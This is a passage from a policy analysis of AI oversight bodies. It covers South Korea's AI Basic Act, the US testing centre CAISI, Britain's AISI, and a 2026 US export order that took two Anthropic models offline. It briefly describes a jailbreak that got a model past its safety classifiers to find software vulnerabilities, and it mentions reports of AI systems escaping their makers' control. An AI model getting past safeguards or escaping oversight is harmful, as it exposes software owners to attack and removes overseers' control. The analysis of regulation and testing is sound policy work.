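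Reynolds is also responsible for the department that promotes AI adoption, so he has more reason than most ministers to notice a law's possible drawbacks. His disagreement with the committee is at least public. It might have stayed private if one technology secretary had settled the matter inside DSIT. Until Parliament acts, AISI can warn a developer and the prime minister that a model is dangerous, but a British regulator can stop its release only if the model breaks a law the regulator already enforces.

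## South Korea's AI law and the ministry that enforces it

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the Ministry of Science and ICT both to build an AI industry and to enforce safety rules on it. In Britain, by contrast, ministers have to press separate regulators to consider growth. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. According to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act's purposes include protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness, but the purpose clause doesn't set which takes priority when they conflict.

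### What the Act promotes and what it requires

The chapter on promotion has 17 articles in the English list from KLRI (2026), a legal research institute. They cover research, training data, start-ups, exports and data centres, among other things. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten articles, six of them on companies' obligations. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawmakers say 80 to 90% of the Act is promotional.

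Companies that offer products or services using generative or "high-impact" AI must tell users so in advance, and they must label what a generative model produces. High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas the law lists, such as health care, drinking water, transport, hiring and loans. Each company judges whether its system qualifies and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system qualifies, the company needs a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the system's results, measures to protect users, and people to supervise it.

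The Act separately requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and send the results to the minister. The duty applies if a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, uses the most advanced technology, and is likely to affect basic rights widely. Min points out in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the computing threshold is ten times the European Union's. Korean companies have less computing power than the leading American ones, so this duty probably falls mostly on foreign developers, whom the ministry has less reason to protect.

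### How the ministry got both jobs

In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) traces the combination to bureaucratic ambition and a political bargain. Park, a law professor in Seoul, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the European Union's AI law, and the ministry has helped to fund his research.

The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of the country's telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its authority to internet companies. Park argues that the ministry wanted a law covering every industry so that it could claim authority over AI before other ministries did. Its first bill stated a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill lapsed in 2024. The version that passed dropped the principle and offered support to industry and safeguards to the critics. Ministry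 officials have informally implied that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI and accepted regulation to get it.

This bargain is a good argument for putting promotion and safety regulation in one law, because a bill with only safety duties might never have passed. But it left enforcement of those duties to a ministry that, according to Park, had wanted the authority more than the rules.

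Park also thinks the ministry later shifted the Act's protections through its own regulations. The Act mostly protects "users" of AI rather than everyone AI affects, and the ministry counts many businesses as users. A bank that buys a loan-screening system may therefore be entitled to protection from the developer, while most of the Act does not cover the applicant the bank rejects.

### From an investigation to a fine

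Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants but has nobody supervising the software. After a complaint, the ministry can open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct the violation. If the company disobeys, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

The law firm Shin & Kim explains in its guide *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) that some breaches can lead to a fine without a prior order.

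| Breach | What the ministry can do first |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance about high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
| Not appointing a Korean representative, for large foreign companies | Fine |
| Not labelling generated material | Order |
| Not managing the risks of high-impact AI | Order |

The power to order a company to stop is serious in principle, but a large company could ignore an order and face a fine smaller than the monthly salaries of some of its engineers. The European Union's law allows fines of up to €35 million.

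박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports figures that a member of the National Assembly obtained for the government's proposed 2027 budget. The ministry would spend 6.149 trillion won, roughly $4 billion, on AI performance and infrastructure. This promotional spending would be about 200,000 times the maximum fine.

The same budget has 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, so the ministry would spend 224 times as much on performance and infrastructure, up from 36 times in 2024. The current ratio makes safety look more neglected than it is, because computer chips cost far more than testers. Without servers, which account for 3.85 trillion won, the ratio would still be about 84 to 1. The safety budget is growing by 36%. At roughly $18 million, it is larger than CAISI's, although it also covers work on deepfakes and ethics.

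The ministry has so much money to give away that its support may give it more influence over companies than its fines do. A Korean developer that depends on the government for computing power would probably fear losing it more than a $20,000 fine. A separate safety agency could not threaten to withdraw that support. The ministry could also use its support to reward careful companies, and the Act already directs public bodies to give priority to high-impact products whose makers have assessed their effects on basic rights. But both approaches work only if the ministry is willing to withhold help from companies it wants to succeed.

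### The year of grace

The ministry began softening its enforcement plans months before the Act took effect. In April 2025 it signalled that it might relax the investigation clause by decree (Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*). By September it planned to defer fines for at least a year. Min quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". In October the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the Assembly that he was considering pausing investigations as well, to ease the burden on start-ups (Asia Business Daily's *Considering Grace Period for AI Basic Act Fact-Finding Authority*).

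Under the final grace period, the ministry will generally not investigate companies, issue corrective orders or impose fines for at least a year from January 2026. The ministry said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Companies' duties under the law still apply during this period.

Companies had almost no time to prepare for the final rules, which was a fair reason to delay enforcement. The ministry issued the enforcement decree one day before the Act took effect and its guidelines on the day itself. But the ministry caused this problem by finishing the rules late, though it had had a year to write them.

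Since then the ministry has mostly given advice. It runs a help desk through a software industry association and has published guidelines on each main duty, according to the US International Trade Administration's summary, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. By late September the desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, and companies were still confused about labels and what counts as high-impact AI (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). That month the ministry began revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, which it hoped to finish by January 2027, or mid-2027 at the latest (서울신문, 2026, *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화*).

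The ministry does not appear to have announced any investigation, order or fine under the Act by early December 2026. Advice can make products safer, particularly when companies don't know what the law requires, but it is less useful against a company that knows its duties and ignores them.

### Amendments and the Safety Institute

The Assembly has added provisions to the Act that promote AI. Since July 2026, public bodies have had to give AI products priority when they buy goods and services. Asia Business Daily reported that officials who buy AI that causes losses are exempt from liability unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The exemption may encourage timid officials to try useful products, but it also gives them less reason to ask whether a product is safe. Another amendment, passed in October, requires organisations to share training data from government projects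 (이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*).

Stricter proposals have moved more slowly. Members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between late June and early August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, and another would make companies set limits on what AI agents may do. Others would loosen the labelling rules. 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that all nine were still at an early stage in August.

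The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, before the Act passed. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory under the science ministry. The Act now gives it a legal basis, which its British and American counterparts lack. The institute studies risks, but the minister holds the powers to investigate and fine. If its researchers found a dangerous flaw in a Korean model, they would have to persuade the ministry to act, and the ministry helps fund such models.

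### The dispute over enforcement

Civic groups wanted the Act to ban some uses of AI, as the European Union does. The day after it took effect, four of them accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The Human Rights Commission had urged the Assembly in 2025 to be careful about postponing the regulatory provisions, and later asked the ministry to strengthen its decree.

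Lee illustrates the critics' concern with Grok's sexualised images, the subject of Ofcom's investigation into X. The Act would have required Grok's developer only to label the images, and the penalty for not doing so would have been the same small fine. Other Korean laws punish people who make sexual deepfakes, so the victims would have had some protection.

Companies have the opposite complaint. On December 8, the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend the grace period, which ends in January 2027 (김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). It argued that detailed standards were still unfinished, and one developer feared having to rebuild systems when the standards changed. In a survey of 101 start-ups taken before the Act took effect, only 2% had a compliance plan and were preparing to follow it. Because of its timing, the survey is weak evidence of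 how ready start-ups are now.

The federation also argued that an extension would suit the Act's original purpose of promoting industry. This is an example of how a dual mandate can weaken enforcement. Korean companies can cite the AI Basic Act's promotional purpose when they ask for leniency, just as companies could cite the FAA's duty to promote aviation before 1996. A regulator with only a safety mandate might still give companies more time because the rules were unclear, but not because enforcement would slow the industry's growth.

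Lee opposes an extension and would prefer to phase in enforcement with larger fines. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours lighter regulation, instead recommends narrowing the Act's definitions and the conditions that trigger regulation. The government had not announced its decision on the grace period when the federation made its request.

Before the Act passed, the ministry defended its combined role as a way of balancing promotion with regulation. On the day the Act took effect, it said that the law "focuses on industry promotion" and keeps regulation to the necessary minimum. A new industry with few proven harms may need only light rules, but this defence does not explain who inside the ministry would argue for safety if a favoured company's product turned out to be dangerous.

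### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the development and use of AI through government guidance and cooperation, and it has no penalties. Companies may have found the Japanese and South Korean laws similar in 2026, because South Korea was hardly using its powers. But the Korean ministry can start enforcing its law whenever it chooses, while Japan would have to pass another law before its approach could include fines. Japan also has less of a dual mandate in AI, because its law gives officials so little safety regulation to enforce.

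### The four questions for the Korean ministry

The ministry has the legal powers to act, except the power to impose a meaningful fine. It is harder to tell whether it has enough experts, because the safety budget covers many kinds of work and nobody has yet seen the ministry handle a difficult case. Min expects serious oversight to come from the country's data protection agency, which has its own law and a stronger record of enforcement. That agency can act when a model misuses personal data, but it probably can't act when a model helps a hacker.

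Under the Act, companies with high-impact systems must publish the main points of their risk plans, whereas developers of the largest models send their risk assessments to the minister. The public therefore depends on the ministry to disclose problems in the most capable models. It is too early to tell whether the ministry would publish a finding that embarrassed a Korean company.

Most of the people who can overrule the ministry's safety staff also have promotional goals. Bae, the minister responsible for both promotion and safety, is also a deputy prime minister. The president and a presidential council on AI strategy rank above him, and the council has told the ministry to amend the Act. The Assembly can intervene, but Park finds that its science committee spends much of its energy on broadcasting disputes. Of the committee's 20 members, 11 are former journalists and three have a background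 in science or technology.

The ministry is not known to have refused a favoured company. This is only weak evidence that it is timid, because it had promised not to investigate most cases during the only year the Act has been in force. Its first hard case could come after January 2027, unless it extends the grace period.

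## The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has no legal powers over developers, unlike South Korea's science ministry, which has legal powers over AI but has hardly used them. Since June 2025, CAISI has been renamed twice, lost two directors and stopped publishing its research. Like the Korean AI Safety Institute, it belongs to a department that promotes the industry it tests, but that may not be the main reason for its troubles.

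### What the department promotes

A 1903 law requires the Commerce Department to "foster, promote, and develop" the country's commerce. This duty is so general that it gives officials no particular reason to favour AI companies over steelmakers or fishing fleets. President Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have given them more specific interests in AI since 2025.

In July 2025 Trump told the department to help American companies sell complete AI packages abroad, from chips to finished applications. The department also argues against foreign rules that would burden these companies. Both jobs give the department a political interest in American models looking safe. If CAISI reported that a leading American model readily helped hackers, a foreign government could cite the report to justify restricting the model, and foreign customers might buy a different one.

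The government's financial interest is mostly in chips. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, roughly a tenth of the company, in return for $8.9 billion in public support, most of which Commerce had already awarded as grants. Each $1 rise in Intel's share price therefore adds about $433 million to the stake's value, or 43 times CAISI's yearly appropriation. The same month, the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences, which Commerce issues. In December Trump announced that the government would get a 25% share for a more powerful Nvidia chip.

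These deals give the government a reason to want high demand for chips, and so for AI in general. They are weaker evidence of a bias towards the companies that build frontier models. Chip sales to China may hurt those companies by helping their Chinese competitors. The deals also bring no money to the officials who test models. The department's political interest in exports is probably the more serious conflict for CAISI, because it concerns the products that CAISI examines.

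### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to lead the government's work on AI safety and test advanced models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, emphasised reducing the risks of models and marking content as AI-generated, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute test their models.

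Under a voluntary agreement of this kind, a company lets the testers use a model, often before release, and the testers tell the company what they find. The company can fix a fault, release the model anyway or stop cooperating. Like their British counterparts, the testers cannot delay a launch if the company disagrees with them.

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". His reason was odd, because the standards were voluntary and had never limited anyone. A rival explanation is that the administration wanted the testers to help the industry grow. In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the renaming "more than cosmetic".

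The centre's new list of tasks, which MeriTalk published, supports both accounts. CAISI would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. But its staff would now also have to represent the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

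Before this change, the conflict was between the institute and other parts of its department. Lutnick gave the centre both jobs. In an office this small, an official who knows that an American model failed a test may work alongside one who is telling European governments not to regulate that model, or may be the same person.

The testing continued, however. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026)). CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its staff as some of the best technical experts in Washington. Later in May the department removed the section about the three agreements from its website without explanation. The White House was drafting an executive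 order on AI at the time, which may be the reason, but nobody has shown a connection.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he lasted four days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce official thanked him for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a different explanation from the Washington Post, that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which had been in a legal and political fight with the Pentagon since February.

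It is reasonable to object to someone testing a former employer's models, but the government could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, and his career was already known when the department hired him. Commerce's promotional mission does not explain his removal well either. Anthropic is one of the country's most successful AI companies, so a department that only wanted to help the industry had no obvious reason to object to him. If the Post is right, the White House overruled Commerce because of a quarrel with one company.

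Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over in late April and resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department's statement, quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, named an acting director but gave no reason for the resignation. In a letter to the department on August 13, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The evidence of an ouster is stronger for Burns than for Fall, who may have had his own reasons to leave.

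Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent institute, NIST, has also been CAISI's acting director since then. In November the centre still had no permanent head. Raman also has a large institute to run, so CAISI has no senior official whose only job is to defend its staff and budget.

### The June order and the end of publication

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they were considering to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a reduced version on June 2, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence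 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a voluntary process. A developer can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides after classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, some of whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not let officials block a release.

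Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. He told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to design the process and to consult Commerce through NIST. On paper this is a step towards separation, because the NSA has no duty to help companies sell AI. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. That would make it a user of the technology, and the nuclear safety convention separates regulators from users as well as promoters. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so they would not catch a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

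In the same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The stated reason was that officials first had to put the June order into effect, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among those who gave the instruction, according to an online news tracker (The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026)). The administration reportedly completed the new framework in early August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, which suggests that the stated reason was not the only one.

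Critics fear that the administration is hiding bad news about American companies. A complete stop to publication would do that, but it also hides bad news about their competitors. Khanna complained that CAISI was refusing to publish what it knew about Chinese models manipulating content. A department focused on promoting American AI would presumably have wanted to publish those findings, just as CAISI published a report in 2025 on the shortcomings and risks of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The stop therefore looks more like a White House attempt to control all information about AI testing than a Commerce Department attempt to protect American companies.

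The White House has been just as secretive about the voluntary framework. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House reviewed a draft with several large technology companies on August 4 but had no plans to let anyone else see it. In a September letter released by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, a group of organisations asked Trump to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary only in name. Commerce had already restricted two Anthropic models in June, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI released the model widely only after the administration approved it in July.

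The think tank worries that a president could use such a system to help a favoured company or hold back its rival. It gives no example of this happening under the framework. But because the rules are secret, neither outsiders nor a company harmed by a decision could tell whether it was made for safety or as a favour.

### A pact, a new name and a task force

On September 29, after a series of reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump met technology executives at the White House. They signed a voluntary safety pact, and he asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). When a reporter asked about guardrails, Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal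 with wrongdoing (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

Prosecutors can punish a company after it breaks a law, but they don't test models for faults that no law covers. CAISI would be the obvious body to check whether companies were keeping their promises. But ABC News reported that almost six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact. The companies have a commercial reason to keep some of their promises, since a serious accident would drive customers away, but this reason is weakest for a company that thinks it is about to lose to a competitor.

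Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He said the reason was that "artificial" was inaccurate, but he also linked the new name to expanding the industry and keeping America's lead over China, so the change was at least partly marketing.

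By October 12, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name puts innovation ahead of standards, but the centre's main job was still to evaluate advanced models. This change seems to have mattered much less than the one in 2025.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. He wrote that it would ensure America "continues to lead the World" and would also protect the interests of all Americans (quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the four-member force (Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026)). Trump has given a dual mandate to a small group just below himself. He has also asked his council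 of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. Sacks, whose concerns reportedly sank the May draft, joined that council earlier in the year.

### Closer to the president

On October 12 Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. If the Commerce official is right, Lutnick had already given up some control of the centre before the White House took the rest, but the official had an obvious interest in presenting the move as the department's idea.

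On November 8, ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think being close to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The optimists have a reasonable case. According to Transformer, CAISI tested one of the Anthropic models shortly before Commerce's June order, but the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president. Someone who works for Kratsios and Cairncross is more likely to be included in the next such decision. After AISI's similar move in Britain, the prime minister had its warning about AI published. A president who takes an interest in the centre could also ask Congress to increase its funding.

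But AISI could still publish when it moved, whereas CAISI cannot. CAISI's staff will reportedly answer to two officials, one of whom, Cairncross, reportedly helped to stop it publishing. A private warning to the president may well change his mind, but if it doesn't, nobody outside will know that he ignored it.

Influence that depends on personal contact can also disappear quickly. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, as receptive to the treasury secretary's concerns about Mythos, while another official continued Sacks's effort to override state AI laws. Wiles left her post after directing AI policy for eight months, and the White House then had to fill what The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* called a void. The centre's closeness to the White House has so far brought no reported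 increase in its budget.

### The same placement in Britain

Until July 2026, AISI was in a similar position inside DSIT, also with no statute and no power to stop a release. But it kept publishing and had far more money than the US centre.

ABC News puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ because ABC News counts only the $10 million a year that Congress appropriates for CAISI, while Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings CAISI's total for the year to $15 million. Both ratios imply a similar British budget, about $80 million in the first case and a little under $90 million in the second. The eightfold ratio is the better guide to what each government has committed to permanently, and the sixfold ratio is the better guide to what the testers could spend this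 year.

AISI also has more than three times as many staff and up to twice as much money per employee. Funding per employee matters because a tester could earn much more at one of the companies being tested.

Companies publish safety documents, known as system cards or model cards, when they release a model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. The cards are an imperfect measure of who found the faults, because companies choose what to include and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. But they do show who gets public credit, which helps a testing body recruit and justify its budget, and CAISI is getting very little of it.

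The comparison is good evidence that putting testers in a promotional ministry does not by itself silence them, but weaker evidence that the placement is harmless, because the British ministry had less to lose than the American one. Most of the models AISI tests come from American companies. A British minister who let AISI embarrass OpenAI risked losing some investment in data centres, whereas an American commerce secretary would be damaging a product that his department was trying to sell abroad. The closest British equivalent to these companies is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and Google was the company that gave AISI a model only after releasing it.

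The two governments also wanted different things from their testing bodies. British prime ministers could use AISI to give their country a say in a technology developed mostly elsewhere. The United States already has the companies that develop it, and Trump has usually treated oversight of them as a burden.

### Commerce, the White House or the missing statute

| Event | Who seems to have decided | What a statute could have provided |
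|---|---|---|
| New name and tasks, June 2025 | Lutnick | Duties that only Congress could change |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | White House, by most accounts | A fixed term for the director |
| Stop to publication, June 2026 | White House | A right to publish |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Unclear | A fixed term, if he was forced out |
| Staff reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | White House, perhaps at Lutnick's invitation | A ban on outside instructions |

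Commerce's mission best explains the first of these events. Lutnick wanted a centre that would help American companies abroad, and he rewrote its tasks to match. There is no public evidence that his department has suppressed a test result to protect a company. Some supporters of American industry want CAISI to do more. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued that more research by CAISI would make American AI more competitive (Budd, 2026). OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. In terms of the multitask model, Budd and OpenAI think testing and promotion complement each other. A large developer may prefer a friendly federal tester to fifty state regulators for its own reasons, but OpenAI's support makes it hard to blame industry pressure alone for CAISI's decline.

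Most of the damage since April 2026 appears to have come from the White House. Moving CAISI to the Energy Department or the Pentagon, as some members of Congress have considered, would not have prevented it, because the president could have given either department the same orders.

The lack of a statute made those orders easy to give, but AISI had no statute either and did much better. A statute that only confirmed the centre's existence and tasks would have stopped none of the events since April. A fixed term and a right to publish would have been more useful. However, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC despite the limits in the 1974 Act, which suggests that even strong wording may not stop a determined president, though it would at least force him to act openly.

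The hardest test of Commerce's dual mandate would be whether Lutnick let CAISI publish a damaging report on an American model while his department was trying to sell that model abroad. The White House has intervened so often that Commerce has not faced this test, and nobody knows what Lutnick would decide on his own.

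## The Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that took the two most capable models from Anthropic, a leading American company, off the market worldwide for almost three weeks. Critics of dual mandates expect a body like the department to go easy on the companies it promotes, but in this case it did not.

### A jailbreak and a 90-minute deadline

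Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past such safeguards.

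The US government and Britain's AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the US government had also approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's.

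At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

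The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American. So by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night about the letter's effect, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

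### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In a letter on June 26, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on future releases. He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

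There are conflicting accounts of CAISI's part in the repairs. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But if CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its tests were a poor reason to pull the model. CAISI could not resolve the conflict because the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments that month.

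Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not want to release models this way in the long term.

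Mitchell reported that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further and that the administration cleared it on July 7 for a wide launch on July 9. A White House official denied any clearance, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." According to Fortune (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, but he did not list them. These changes and the delay support the Center for American Progress's argument that the system is voluntary only in name.

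### Export law and a model that stays in the country

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that a particular product now needs a licence. The department can send such a letter quickly in an emergency because it does not have to write a public rule first, and it can easily aim the letter at a single firm. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

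Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa had opened Mythos 5 at Anthropic's San Francisco office, the government would have treated this as an export to Canada. The rule makes sense for blueprints or source code, which the engineer could take home. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends prompts to a server and gets answers back, without ever receiving the model. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

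According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it is unsettled whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes two earlier Commerce opinions that suggest Anthropic doesn't. In 2009, the department advised that a company renting out computing power was not the exporter of what its customers made with it. In 2011, it added that such a company did not need deemed export licences for its foreign IT staff. Both opinions concerned customers' technology on rented computers, however, while Fable 5 is Anthropic's own product.

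The department's best argument is that a hostile government can use a hacking tool over the internet without having a copy of it, so a law that controls only copies would miss much of the danger. But this may be a better argument for changing the law than for stretching it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order also raised free speech questions, because courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech.

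Legion LegalTech, a software company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The company dropped its case after access returned, as its law firm notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore did not settle whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could send another company the same kind of letter.

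### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but he had called Amodei at President Trump's direction, a US official told Axios. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that Amodei spoke to about six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in three calls. Kessler and three White House aides joined some of the calls. One official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

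Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The Treasury was thus involved in both raising the alarm and ending the shutdown, although Commerce held the legal power.

CAISI's tests shortly before the shutdown seem to have had little effect on the decision to impose the order, although its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models were already offline. The government's specialist testers therefore had more influence over when the models could return than over the decision to take them offline.

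### The government's account and Anthropic's

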